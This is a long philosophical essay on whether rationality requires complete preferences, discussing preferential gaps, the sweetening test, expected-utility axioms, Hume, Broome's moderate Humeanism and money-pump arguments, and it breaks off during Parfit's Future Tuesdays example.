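# Does Rational Agency Require Complete Preferences?

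## What does it mean for preferences to be complete?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. It starts from preferences, which are comparative attitudes, such as preferring tea to coffee or a dull, safe job to an exciting, precarious one. An agent's preferences are complete when, for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Economists and decision theorists usually assume that a rational agent's preferences are complete, and much of the mathematics of choice depends on this assumption.

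In 1962, the game theorist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes him, calls the assumption highly artificial, and develops a theory of choice without it. The paper still advises theorists to have a good reason for dropping completeness and to watch what else changes when they do.

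### Four attitudes from one relation

Completeness is defined in terms of a single relation, "at least as preferred as", which theorists call weak preference and write X ≽ Y. For any two options X and Y, X may or may not be at least as preferred as Y, and Y may or may not be at least as preferred as X, which gives four cases.

| X ≽ Y? | Y ≽ X? | The agent's attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Strict preference for X, written X ≻ Y |
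| No | Yes | Strict preference for Y, written Y ≻ X |
| Yes | Yes | Indifference, written X ∼ Y |
| No | No | A preferential gap, written X ∥ Y |

Completeness is the axiom that for any options X and Y, the agent weakly prefers X to Y (X ≽ Y) or Y to X (Y ≽ X). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives an equivalent version, in which the agent prefers X to Y, prefers Y to X, or is indifferent between them.

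In ordinary speech, "I don't prefer either" covers both of the bottom rows, so it's natural to suspect that they are one attitude under two names. The definitions alone do little to settle this. Gustafsson (2022), who defends the standard theory in *Money-Pump Arguments* and thinks rationality requires completeness, points out that both relations are symmetrical. If an agent satisfies every axiom of the theory and we relabel each of its indifferences as a gap, nothing changes for practical purposes. So completeness matters only if an agent with a gap does something differently from an agent who is indifferent.

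### The sweetening test

Suppose a graduate has two job offers, one as a solicitor at £45,000 and one as an orchestral clarinettist at £30,000. She has thought about both and doesn't prefer either. Is she indifferent?

Suppose the solicitor's salary rises by one pound. She likes money, so she prefers the law at £45,001 to the law at £45,000. If she had been indifferent between the original offers, the extra pound should now make her prefer the law to the alternative. It probably doesn't, and she is as stuck as before. In that case she had a preferential gap between the original offers rather than indifference.

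Decision theorists call the improved offer a sweetening. In Gustafsson's definition, a sweetening of an option is just like the original except that it is certainly better in some respect the agent cares about; a souring is certainly worse in such a respect. If A is the original legal job, A+ is the sweetened one and A− a soured one. An agent who is indifferent between two options will prefer either one if it is sweetened even slightly, but if the agent has a gap between them, the gap will remain after at least some sweetenings. It need not remain after all of them, since an extra £50,000 a year might well lead the graduate to prefer the legal job.

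The two careers come from the philosopher Joseph Raz, but the salaries do not. Raz was asking which career is better, not which one a person prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that if the two careers were equal in value, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, which seems wrong. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research, lists Raz's 1985 version of this "small-improvement argument" alongside versions by Ronald de Sousa (1974) and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (1985). Philosophers disagree about whether such cases prove that rational people have gaps in their preferences, but the test at least gives the word "gap" a meaning.

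One limit of this test is that the agent must notice the sweetening and care about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on preferences describes a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste a single grain, so a drinker who dislikes sugar may be indifferent between each cup and its neighbour while clearly preferring the first cup to the last. Failing to respond to one grain shows only the limits of the drinker's palate. The graduate, by contrast, can tell the two salaries apart and has a clear preference between them for the same job.

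The other limit is that the test doesn't reveal why the agent has a gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts cases of incompleteness by how the agent could resolve them. Sometimes there is a definite ranking that she hasn't yet found, for lack of knowledge or reflection. Sometimes she could settle the matter in several ways, and nothing about her now determines which. And sometimes she can't settle it because she has no way to weigh the considerations against each other, as in the encyclopedia's example of a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. An extra pound may fail to sway the agent in any of these cases. But someone who would discover a complete ranking by thinking harder is hardly a counterexample to completeness as an ideal, whereas someone who has thought as hard as anyone could and still has no ranking might be.

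### "But she has to choose something"

According to revealed preference theory, a preference is just a disposition to choose, so whether the graduate takes one of the jobs or turns both down, her choice shows what she prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, by Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, reports that this theory has recent defenders, at least within empirical economics, but that most philosophers and decision theorists think of a preference as a kind of judgment that explains choices and is not identical with them. On that view, the graduate can toss a coin, become a solicitor, and still have no preference for the law.

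An agent's behaviour can be evidence of a gap in its preferences if we observe more than one choice. Suppose an agent reliably chooses A+ over A, but its choices vary between A and B, and also between A+ and B. Indifference doesn't fit that pattern. A single forced choice between A and B looks the same whether the agent was indifferent, had a gap, or mildly preferred the option it took.

This causes trouble wherever people collect preferences by questionnaire. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises the problem for the data that developers use to align AI systems with human values. The people who supply the data must generally pick one of two alternatives and can't report that the two are incomparable, so their answers aren't evidence that their preferences are complete. The paper concludes that the whole procedure is flawed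 from the start, but the point doesn't require so strong a conclusion.

### Utility functions and the four axioms

Completeness is central to the theory of choice because of a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. They considered preferences over lotteries. A lottery is any assignment of probabilities to outcomes. It could be a coin toss between a concert and an evening at home, or a concert for certain. In its modern form, their theory has four axioms.

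- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent finds X at least as preferred as Y, or Y at least as preferred as X.
- Transitivity: weak preference carries along a chain, so an agent that finds X at least as preferred as Y, and Y at least as preferred as Z, must also find X at least as preferred as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers some chance of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise.
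- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y in its eyes, and some other mixture of X and Z is worse.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability. If the concert has utility 10, a film 6 and an evening at home 0, then a coin toss between the concert and home has an expected utility of 5, and the agent prefers the film. In symbols, with u for the utility function and p_X(o) for the probability of outcome o in lottery X:

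X ≽ Y if and only if Σ u(o) p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o) p_Y(o)

For lotteries with finitely many outcomes, an agent satisfies the four axioms exactly when there is a function u such that the agent ranks all lotteries by their expected value of u. The values of u summarise the agent's preferences and needn't measure pleasure or anything else in its head. The theorem doesn't show whether an agent ought to satisfy the axioms.

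*Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025), a mathematical study of agents who satisfy some of the standard axioms and break others, describes completeness as a necessary condition for representing preferences by a utility function. The graduate's example shows why. Let A be the legal job, A+ the same job with the extra pound, and B the clarinettist's job. Suppose we could assign each option a number so that one option has a higher number than another exactly when she strictly prefers it.

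1. She prefers neither A nor B, so u(A) = u(B).
2. She prefers neither A+ nor B, so u(A+) = u(B).
3. It follows that u(A+) = u(A), yet she prefers A+ to A, so u(A+) must be greater than u(A).

No cleverer choice of numbers will help. Of any two real numbers, one is greater or they are equal, and a scale with that property has no place for a gap. (Theorists who give up completeness typically replace the single utility function with a family of them.)

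Completeness also matters because Gustafsson assumes it in his arguments for the other three axioms, Transitivity, Independence and Continuity. He defends every axiom except Continuity with money pumps, sequences of offers that lead an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free, and his argument for Continuity comes close to one. His argument for completeness doesn't rely on the other axioms. If it fails, the other three arguments, at least as he gives them, lose a premise.

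### A norm, a cost and a forecast

People who discuss completeness often fail to distinguish three kinds of claim. The first is that rationality requires complete preferences, which is a claim about how agents ought to be. The second is that agents with incomplete preferences incur losses when they face certain choices. The third is a prediction that real agents, human or artificial, will have complete preferences.

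Gustafsson argues that rationality requires complete preferences because an agent without them can end up paying for what it could have kept for free. His argument needs the extra principle that a rational agent doesn't end up paying in this way, and a critic could accept his account of the trades while rejecting that principle.

Getting from the cost to the forecast requires a different extra premise, about what agents do when their preferences are costly. AI Impacts, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, grants that agents generally have an incentive to become more coherent, which roughly means closer to what the axioms describe. But it adds that this incentive may not change a given agent at a given time and, for all anyone knows, is often too weak to matter.

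The forecast could also come true for reasons unrelated to losses. The philosopher Elliott Thornley takes this view in *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?* (2024), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. He denies that any theorem shows that agents must either maximise expected utility or pursue strategies worse than others available to them. But he allows that future artificial agents trained in the standard way might still be representable as maximising expected utility.

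The prediction that preferences will be complete looks doubtful for human beings, but that doesn't affect the norm that they should be. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports experimental data on choice under uncertainty in which departures from completeness and transitivity occur together. Few theorists would infer from these data that transitivity is optional for a rational agent, and the data can't show that completeness is optional either.

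### Two theses

The dispute over completeness is about whether an agent can have preferential gaps without being in any way irrational. Many philosophers think it can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives their usual reason, which is that rationality constrains the judgments an agent actually holds but doesn't require it to hold a judgment in the first place.

Some defenders of gaps base their case on the instrumental view of reasoning, a broader thesis that reasoning is a means to fulfilling preferences and does not determine what they must be. If the graduate's reasoning is there to help her get what she wants, it has to start from what she already wants. When she has no preference between the law and the clarinet, her reasoning has nothing to serve yet, and it seems odd to say she reasons badly because she doesn't want one job more than the other.

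The instrumental view supports the permissibility of gaps less strongly than it seems to. Steele and Stefánsson describe decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate, but it still asks what conditions an agent's preferences should satisfy. A theorist can insist that the graduate's preferences fit together without telling her which job to prefer, and completeness might be part of fitting together. She could satisfy completeness by preferring the law, preferring the clarinet, or being indifferent.

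Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey's 1983 work, allow an agent's preferences to have gaps, as long as the gaps could be filled without violating Transitivity or any other requirement of rationality. The graduate meets this weaker condition because she could rank the clarinet above both versions of the legal job, below both, or between them. Someone who prefers law to music, music to teaching, and teaching to law does not meet it, because adding preferences would not remove the cycle.

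## What does it mean to say that reasoning serves preferences?

People who say that reasoning serves preferences often have the philosopher David Hume in mind. He wrote in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". By passions he meant desires, aversions and emotions of every kind, including mild ones. It is easy to read more into his remark than his arguments support.

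### What Hume thought reason could do

Hume thought that reason and passion never compete to control what we do, although many people still find it natural to think they do. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Reason is the Slave to the Passions* (2021) illustrates the supposed contest with a piece of cake. Your stomach tells you to eat it, your brain tells you to refuse, and you act rationally if your brain wins. G. J. Mattey, in notes also titled *Of the influencing motives of the will*, traces this view back at least as far as Plato's *Republic* and names the Stoics as its most prominent advocates.

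According to Hume, reason works out relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and discovers causes and effects from experience. Neither kind of reasoning moves anyone to act on its own. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt, and the total wouldn't interest him if he didn't care about debts or money. More generally, Hume says, we don't care whether one thing causes another if we are indifferent to both.

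Hume infers that reason can't resist a passion either. Only an impulse in the opposite direction can hold back the desire for cake. If reason could supply that impulse, it could also move us to act by itself, and he has just argued that it can't. So another passion must be holding the dieter back. Hume thinks that some passions are calm, such as the love of life, kindness to children and a general appetite for what is good, and that people mistake them for reason because they cause little disturbance. When calm passions prevail over violent ones, we call it strength of mind.

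Hume's other argument bears more directly on preferences. He thinks that to be contrary to reason is to misrepresent how things are. A belief can be true or false because it represents the world, but a passion doesn't represent anything. Hume says that a man's anger no more refers to some other object than his thirst or his height does. So on his view, a passion can't be contrary to reason.

We do call some passions unreasonable, though, and Hume allows this in two cases:

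- The passion rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, like fear of a burglar when the house is empty.
- The person acts on the passion but chooses means that won't achieve the end, because he is wrong about causes and effects.

Even then, Hume says, only the judgment is strictly unreasonable, and the passion gives way once the person sees the mistake. Someone who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops longing for it when you convince him that it isn't. Where there is no such mistake, the understanding "can neither justify nor condemn" the passion. This is why Hume says it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger, or to prefer what one admits is one's lesser good to one's greater good.

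### Was Hume an instrumentalist?

An essay from Philosophy Press attributes to Hume the view that our passions give us all our goals and that reason's practical role is to work out how to fulfil them. His text supports that reading. 1000-Word Philosophy goes further, saying that for Hume, acting rationally means going along with our desires. That view is harder to find in his text, because it turns a claim about what reason can do into a standard people can meet or fail to meet.

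The modern instrumental view usually includes such a standard. Suppose a graduate wants above all to become a solicitor, knows that she must post a form by Friday, and doesn't bother. A modern instrumentalist will call her irrational, since she should either post the form or give up the ambition. But neither of Hume's two cases applies to her, because she believes in nothing that doesn't exist and she is right about what the form would do. Hume does say that a desire for an end spreads to whatever we discover will bring it about, but he is describing how people's minds work, not setting a rule that the graduate has broken. He also remarks that people often knowingly act against their interest, and he doesn't call them unreasonable for it.

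Hume agrees with modern instrumentalists that reason doesn't give us our ends. But unlike them, he doesn't say, at least in this part of the *Treatise*, that rationality requires us to take the means to those ends.

Hume doesn't discuss incomplete preferences here, but his test is easy to apply to them. The graduate with a gap between the legal job and the clarinettist's needn't be wrong about either career, so by Hume's standard her preferences aren't contrary to reason. Now suppose she prefers law to music, music to teaching, and teaching to law. She needn't be wrong about anything here either, so anyone who relies on Hume to excuse gaps must also excuse cycles.

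Hume could perhaps rule out cycles another way, since he describes preferring one thing to another as having "a more ardent affection" for it. If each option had a fixed amount of ardour, nobody could have cyclical or incomplete preferences. But Hume thinks that a trivial good can, in certain circumstances, produce a stronger desire than the most valuable enjoyment, so the amount doesn't seem to be fixed. Even if it were, completeness would be a fact of human psychology rather than a demand of reason.

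### The exchange on LessWrong

In the 2024 LessWrong discussion *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?*, two commenters disagreed about whether ideal reasoning requires complete preferences. The first thought that Aumann's case for dropping the completeness axiom gives a better theory of how people, businesses and other existing agents reason, but not a better theory of ideal reasoning. Some of Aumann's examples are open to this objection, because they involve choices that are too complex for intuition but that a reasoner without our limits might not find hard.

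The first commenter also predicted that agents with preference gaps would either be exploitable through a series of bets or act exactly as if they followed one of the complete utility functions compatible with their preferences. The commenter conceded that this would be hard to demonstrate, because it was unclear what behaviour corresponds to a gap.

The second commenter replied that "ideal reasoning" was a distraction, because reasoning is "a means to an end, namely the fulfillment of preferences", and doesn't constrain what those preferences must be. The commenter also pointed out that Aumann had found completeness hard to accept both as a description of people and as a norm. A gap in an agent's preferences shows up in its behaviour in the sweetening test. Even if the second part of the prediction were true, we would learn little from it about an agent with gaps, because many different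 outcomes could count as the one the agent was aiming for.

The reply's main argument can be set out in steps:

1. An agent reasons in order to fulfil its preferences.
2. Reasoning of this kind doesn't constrain what the preferences must be, with one exception.
3. The exception is that an agent may try to revise its preferences if they would otherwise cost it resources, as intransitive preferences can when someone offers the agent a money pump.
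4. Even then, the agent needn't revise them. If it determines that it won't meet a money pump in real life, it can decide that the revision would be a waste of resources.
5. So a flaw of this sort in a preference ranking is necessary for such losses but not sufficient for them.
6. Therefore incomplete preferences violate ideal reasoning no more than a preference for black cats over orange cats does. They are orthogonal to reasoning, or close to it, where reasoning means optimisation.

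The exception in steps 3 and 4 fits the instrumental view well. The agent revises its preferences because it already wants to keep its money, so the revision serves a preference that it has. AI Impacts makes a related point when it says that coherence arguments apply only to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart. (Whether an agent may disregard a loss because it is unlikely is a separate dispute.)

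Gaps should also be easier to revise than cycles, since removing a cycle requires giving up a preference, while the graduate can fill a gap and keep every preference she already has. An agent with reason to expect losses from its gaps would therefore have less to lose by filling them than by removing a cycle. The reply allows for revision when it benefits the agent, so this doesn't refute it, but that exception could matter more for completeness than for transitivity.

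### Is incompleteness orthogonal to optimisation?

Two things are orthogonal if they vary independently, as latitude and longitude do. The second commenter described reasoning as maximising "the utility function". But an agent with gaps in its preferences has no single utility function that captures them, so it isn't obvious what it is supposed to maximise.

*Optimization and Beyond*, a paper on rational choice that won the Isaac Levi Prize for 2023, describes the usual approach more carefully. According to the paper, theorists set aside the question of what ultimately matters and still say that rational agents ought to choose the best alternative, provided that there is one. If the graduate has a gap between her two job offers, neither is at least as preferred as the other, so neither is the best. Incomplete preferences can therefore leave her with nothing to optimise.

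Rational agency doesn't always require complete preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who has to pick one of five objects. If one is her clear favourite, she can take it without deciding how the other four compare, though those comparisons could matter if her favourite were no longer available.

The second commenter could still make a weaker claim, that an agent doesn't acquire complete preferences just by getting better at optimising. The graduate could become excellent at working out which law firm would pay her most and which orchestra would give her the most solos, and still have no preference between the two careers. This seems right, and it may be all the commenter meant by "close to" orthogonal. But it leaves open whether the graduate ought to have a preference or be indifferent.

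### Black cats, orange cats and missing preferences

The comparison with cats is meant to settle that question, since nobody thinks it irrational to prefer black cats to orange ones. But it compares two different types of thing. A preference for black cats over orange ones ranks two particular options. Completeness and transitivity are properties of a person's whole preference relation, because completeness concerns every pair of options and transitivity concerns every chain of three.

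Suppose we swap "black cat" and "orange cat" throughout a person's preferences. If she preferred black cats, she now prefers orange ones, so the content of her preferences has changed. But the swap doesn't affect whether her preferences are complete or contain a cycle.

The same holds for any relabelling of the options. Let π be a rule that exchanges options one for one, and define a new relation ≽′ so that X ≽′ Y exactly when π(X) ≽ π(Y). If the old relation is complete, then for any X and Y, either π(X) ≽ π(Y) or π(Y) ≽ π(X). So either X ≽′ Y or Y ≽′ X, and the new relation is also complete. A similar argument works for transitivity, but not for liking black cats, because a relabelling can exchange black cats with white ones and so reverse a preference between them.

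The graduate would violate completeness in the same way if the gap lay between two breeds of cat instead of between law and the clarinet. A gap still looks like a particular preference because we can point to the single pair of options where it occurs.

The argument is just as good if we replace "incomplete" with "intransitive" in step 6. Steps 1 to 5 don't mention completeness, and the example in step 3 is about intransitivity. So if the argument shows that gaps in preferences are no more irrational than a taste for black cats, it shows the same about preferring law to music, music to teaching, and teaching to law. The second commenter might accept this, having written that an agent isn't required to repair circular preferences. But many critics of completeness can't accept it, because they believe that rationality requires transitivity.

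The comparison needs a further premise. One candidate is that rationality places no constraints on the structure of preferences. The comparison is then fair, and it covers cycles as well as gaps. The other candidate is that rationality does constrain structure but doesn't require completeness. This would allow gaps without allowing cycles, but it is the claim in dispute, and the example of the cats gives us no reason to believe it.

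The graduate's case doesn't supply a reason either, because she can't satisfy both completeness and transitivity. If she were indifferent between the clarinet and each version of the legal job, as completeness requires, transitivity would make her indifferent to the extra pound, which she isn't. The usual argument assumes transitivity and concludes that completeness fails. In *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, Thomas Raleigh shows that such arguments can just as well assume completeness and conclude that transitivity fails. He says neither version succeeds without an independent reason to prefer one axiom to the other.

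### How much can rationality demand?

There are three positions on what rationality can demand of a person's preferences. On the first, it demands nothing, although the beliefs behind the preferences may be mistaken. On the second, it makes structural demands but doesn't care what the preferences are about. On the third, it also makes substantive demands, so that some things are irrational to want. The positions typically give these verdicts:

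| Position | Black cats over orange cats | Law over music, music over teaching, teaching over law | The world's destruction over a scratched finger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Structural constraints only | Permissible | Irrational | Permissible |
| Constraints on content as well | Permissible | Irrational | Irrational |

The table has no column for preference gaps because only the first position settles whether they are rationally permissible. If rationality requires nothing of preferences, it doesn't require them to be complete. Supporters of the other two positions still have to decide whether completeness is one of the structural constraints.

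Hume's test yields the first position. The second is common among economists. *Rationality of Belief*, a paper on how far economic theory should constrain what people believe, says that the mathematical properties of a utility function restrict the form of preferences but not their content. They can't imply, for example, that it is irrational not to save for retirement, which is the sort of verdict that the third position makes possible. (The philosopher John Broome doubts that the second position is stable, because constraints on structure may have no force without some constraints on content.)

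The paper gives two justifications for using a minimal theory of rationality. Such a theory lets economists avoid murky and possibly endless arguments about the "true" nature of rationality, and exclude no more kinds of behaviour than they have to. These are good reasons for economists to use the theory, but they don't show that its axioms are requirements of rationality. The second could even count against completeness, since a theory without that axiom would exclude less.

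Someone who holds the instrumental view can take either of the first two positions. The view is about what reasoning is for, and it implies that reasoning can't require the graduate to want a legal career unless something she already wants would lead her there. That conflicts with at least some versions of the third position. It doesn't conflict with a rule against cycles, because the graduate could obey the rule by giving up whichever of the three preferences she likes. She can choose her own preferences, but reasoning can't serve them unless they are consistent.

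This suggests a way to derive structural constraints from the instrumental view after all. If reasoning is there to serve preferences, perhaps they must at least be preferences that it can serve. Suppose somebody offers the graduate with cyclical preferences all three jobs. Whichever she takes, she prefers another, so she can't reason her way to a job that she wouldn't rather exchange. The graduate with a gap can take either the legal job or the clarinettist's, and she won't prefer any other job on offer. So there seems to be an instrumental difference between cycles and gaps, of the kind that critics of completeness need.

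But the constraint is weaker than transitivity. The graduate will have an option to which she prefers nothing else on offer as long as her list of options is finite and contains no cycle of strict preferences. She can start with any option and keep moving to one she prefers. Without a cycle she never returns to an option she has left, so on a finite list she must eventually stop. This argument assumes neither completeness nor full transitivity. The coffee drinker who can't taste a single grain of sugar violates transitivity, being indifferent between each cup and the next but preferring the first to the last. Yet the drinker prefers no cup to the first, so reasoning can still support choosing it.

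A supporter of the first position needn't accept even the rule against cycles. The supporter can say that when the graduate with the cycle has all three jobs in front of her, her reasoning can no longer help her choose, but this doesn't make her preferences irrational, just as the lack of a road to an island doesn't make it irrational to want to go there. To disagree, we would have to add that people ought to have preferences that their reasoning can serve. That demand on preferences doesn't follow from the claim that reasoning is a means to fulfilling them.

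## Can rationality constrain the structure of preferences without constraining their content?

Some people think that rationality constrains only the structure of preferences. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), John Broome calls them moderate Humeans, and he uses "extreme Humeans" for people who think rationality doesn't constrain preferences at all. Both groups believe that no preference is irrational on its own.

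Broome thinks moderates accept two kinds of constraint. The first links means to ends. If you prefer the results of action A to those of action B, and don't care about the actions themselves, it's irrational to prefer B to A. The second is consistency, which decision theory spells out in axioms such as transitivity. Broome credits Hume himself with the first constraint, but Hubin (1999), in *What's Special About Humeanism*, doubts that Hume had a theory of practical rationality at all.

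Broome argues that the moderate position is unstable. Anyone who holds it must either become an extreme Humean or stop being a Humean.

### Home, Rome and the mountains

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, retells Broome's example of Maurice, who can stay at home, visit Rome or go mountaineering. Maurice prefers home to Rome because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down mountaineering to stay at home. He doesn't think it would be cowardly to choose Rome over mountaineering, because he sees visiting Rome as cultured.

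Maurice's preferences form a cycle, H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H, yet he seems sensible. The obvious explanation is that "home" covers two different outcomes: staying home when the alternative was Rome, H(R), and staying home when the alternative was mountaineering, H(M). His preferences are then H(R) ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H(M), which isn't a cycle. Decision theorists call this move reindividuating the outcomes.

The move often seems right. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, gives an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest chooses one of two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for her host. She takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but out of politeness she takes the small apple over the big one. Few people would call her irrational.

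Unfortunately, the same move removes anyone's cycle. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, whose only objective is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He has these preferences because he hates the thought of buying Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen, and feels similarly about the other pairs. If we split Fiat in two, as we split home, his cycle disappears too.

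If options can always be distinguished by what the person would turn down to get them, no pattern of choices between pairs of options can violate transitivity. A preference for X over Y becomes X(Y) ≻ Y(X), where X(Y) means X when Y is turned down. Each option described this way appears in exactly one of the person's choices, so the preferences never form the chains to which transitivity applies.

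To give transitivity some force, Broome says, we have to limit the distinctions, and he offers two ways of doing so:

- We count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.
- We count them as different, but say that rationality requires indifference between them unless they differ in such a way.

Broome regards these as essentially the same condition. Either way, Herb isn't entitled to prefer buying a Fiat when the alternative was a Renault to buying a Fiat when the alternative was a Volkswagen. But saying so judges one particular preference, which a Humean isn't supposed to do.

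On Broome's own theory, Maurice isn't irrational, because cowardice makes staying at home a worse outcome. Filipović doubts that this standard is clear enough to use. Suppose Maurice isn't worried about cowardice, but would watch a documentary about mountains at home and feel silly for having refused to climb one. We can't tell whether this makes staying at home worse until we know whether Maurice may rationally treat it as a different outcome, but we were supposed to use the standard to decide that.

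### What Maurice cares about

James Dreier replied to Broome in 1996 by asking about Maurice's preference between H(R) and mountaineering. Since Maurice prefers H(R) to Rome and Rome to mountaineering, transitivity requires him to prefer H(R) to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because if mountaineering is on offer, staying at home means turning it down, but he can imagine the pair and have a preference. As Mamou reports Dreier's view, Maurice is rational if he does care about the relation between staying at home and what he turned down. If he hasn't noticed the cycle, or has noticed it and doesn't care, he is irrational.

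This lets transitivity rule out some combinations of preferences without telling Maurice what to care about, but his choices alone can't show whether he violates it. Broome foresaw this, and says that a moderate must allow any pattern of "practical" preferences, meaning preferences between options a person could actually choose between. That should trouble an economist who identifies preferences with choices more than a philosopher who thinks of them as judgments.

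Mamou objects that Dreier's test gives the wrong answer for some people. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for her the special case is Rome, because going there when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She seems as reasonable as he does, yet she fails the test because nothing suggests that she would prefer staying at home to the mountains even if the alternative had been Rome. Dreier could extend the test to every option, but Mamou thinks people would then have to check too many imaginary comparisons before they could claim to be rational. That doesn't seem to follow, because people can have consistent preferences without having checked them.

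Mamou replies that decision theory applies only once we have described the choice, and that the description must include everything the agent cares about. If Maurice cares only about the destination, there are three options and his preferences are irrational. If he also cares about cowardice, there are four options and his preferences are rational. Maurice can't claim that both descriptions are complete. Mamou leaves the question of which one is right to a separate theory of representation, and admits that an argument against Humeans might succeed within that theory.

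Philip Pettit had already suggested that decision theory needs outside help of this kind. He thinks people want things for their properties. A trip to the cinema might appeal to someone as an evening out but put him off because it would disappoint his mother. On Pettit's view, we have to use everyday psychology to work out which properties matter to a person, and so which outcomes are different for him.

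These replies all make the limit on redescription a fact about the agent. I may split an outcome in two only if the agent cares about the difference. This keeps transitivity from being empty, because plenty of people with cyclic preferences don't care about what they turned down. But it also means that if Herb's hatred is sincere, a moderate has to call him rational and drop the claim that he only wants a higher return. Filipović would find that hard to accept, but it doesn't seem much worse than other things Humeans accept, such as that it can be rational to prefer the destruction of the world.

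Letting outcomes depend on the alternatives also conflicts with the theorems that derive a utility function from preferences. These theorems assume that any outcome can appear in any lottery, but no lottery can offer H(R) when Rome isn't the alternative. Wedgwood points out in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* that the enormous set of lotteries the theorems need therefore doesn't exist. He thinks this is fatal to the view that utility is just another way of describing a preference ranking.

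Filipović would instead stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity is a requirement in some domains and not in others. This keeps the axiom strong where it applies, but it gives up the idea that rationality has the same requirements in every domain.

### Gustafsson's version

Some defenders of the standard theory accept that rationality can require indifference. Gustafsson needs a limit on redescription because someone with cyclical preferences could otherwise escape his money pumps. She could say that paying for A when she could have kept it for free isn't the same outcome as merely having A with a little less money. Under his Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference, which blocks this reply, we should treat two final outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between getting one for certain and getting the other for certain.

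Gustafsson prefers his wording to Broome's because of preferential gaps. Broome distinguishes two outcomes only if a person may rationally prefer one of them. If two outcomes are so different that rationality requires a gap between them, nobody may rationally prefer either, so Broome's principle treats them as the same outcome. Gustafsson's principle distinguishes them because a gap isn't indifference.

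If rationality requires completeness, the two principles are equivalent, because a person who is not allowed to prefer either outcome or to have a gap must be indifferent. So the choice between the principles matters only if rationality sometimes allows gaps. Gustafsson thinks it never does, but he has chosen a principle that his opponents can also accept.

His principle might seem to conflict with the logic of identity. Suppose you can taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with three, but not between one lump and two, or between two and three. If rationality requires indifference whenever you can't tell two cups apart, then one lump is the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, but one isn't the same as three. Gustafsson replies that you can tell one lump from two indirectly, because only the cup with one lump tastes different from the cup with three.

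Neither the principle nor the axioms of expected utility theory specify when rationality requires indifference. Gustafsson describes the theory as a structural requirement, but his argument for it also needs some substantive requirements. These are modest, since they only require people not to care about certain things, without requiring them to want anything, but a Humean still can't accept them.

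### Does the challenge apply to completeness?

Redescribing the options can remove a cycle from someone's preferences, but it can't fill a gap. Suppose the graduate has no preference between the legal job (A) and the clarinettist's job (B), and isn't indifferent between them either. If we redescribe the options as "the legal job when the alternative was the clarinettist's" and "the clarinettist's job when the alternative was the legal one", the gap remains. So completeness doesn't become an empty requirement in the way that transitivity does.

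Describing options more finely makes completeness more demanding. Three options form three pairs. If we split each option according to which of the others an agent turned down, we get six options and fifteen pairs. Completeness would require her to have an attitude to all fifteen pairs, though she could face a choice between the two options in only three of them. Dreier's reply to Broome makes some of these imaginary comparisons matter, so anyone who uses it to defend transitivity should expect completeness to look less plausible.

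The challenge does affect the evidence for gaps. In the sweetening test, the extra pound leaves the graduate as stuck as before. A determined defender of completeness could say that she is indifferent all the same, and that B is two outcomes:

1. She is indifferent between A and B(A), the clarinet when the alternative was the original legal job.
2. She is indifferent between A+ and B(A+), the clarinet when the alternative was the better-paid legal job.
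3. She prefers A+ to A, so she must also prefer B(A+) to B(A).

On this account, she has complete and transitive preferences, and she likes being a clarinettist slightly more if she has given up an extra pound for it. Hardly anyone has such a preference. But if we place no limits on redescription, we can explain away every result of the test in this way, so nothing could count as evidence of a gap in someone's preferences.

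We can rule out the redescription by saying either that the graduate doesn't care which salary she turned down or that rationality requires her not to care. Critics of completeness therefore need one of these limits as much as defenders of transitivity do. The first limit, which is factual, is enough for the critics and lets them remain Humeans.

### Future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit thought that rationality constrains the content of preferences much more directly. He imagined a man who cares equally about all his future pleasures and pains, except those that fall on a Tuesday. He doesn't care about those at all until Tuesday comes, when he cares about them in the normal way. On Sunday, he would rather have agony on Tuesday than a mild pain on Wednesday, even though he knows the agony will hurt.

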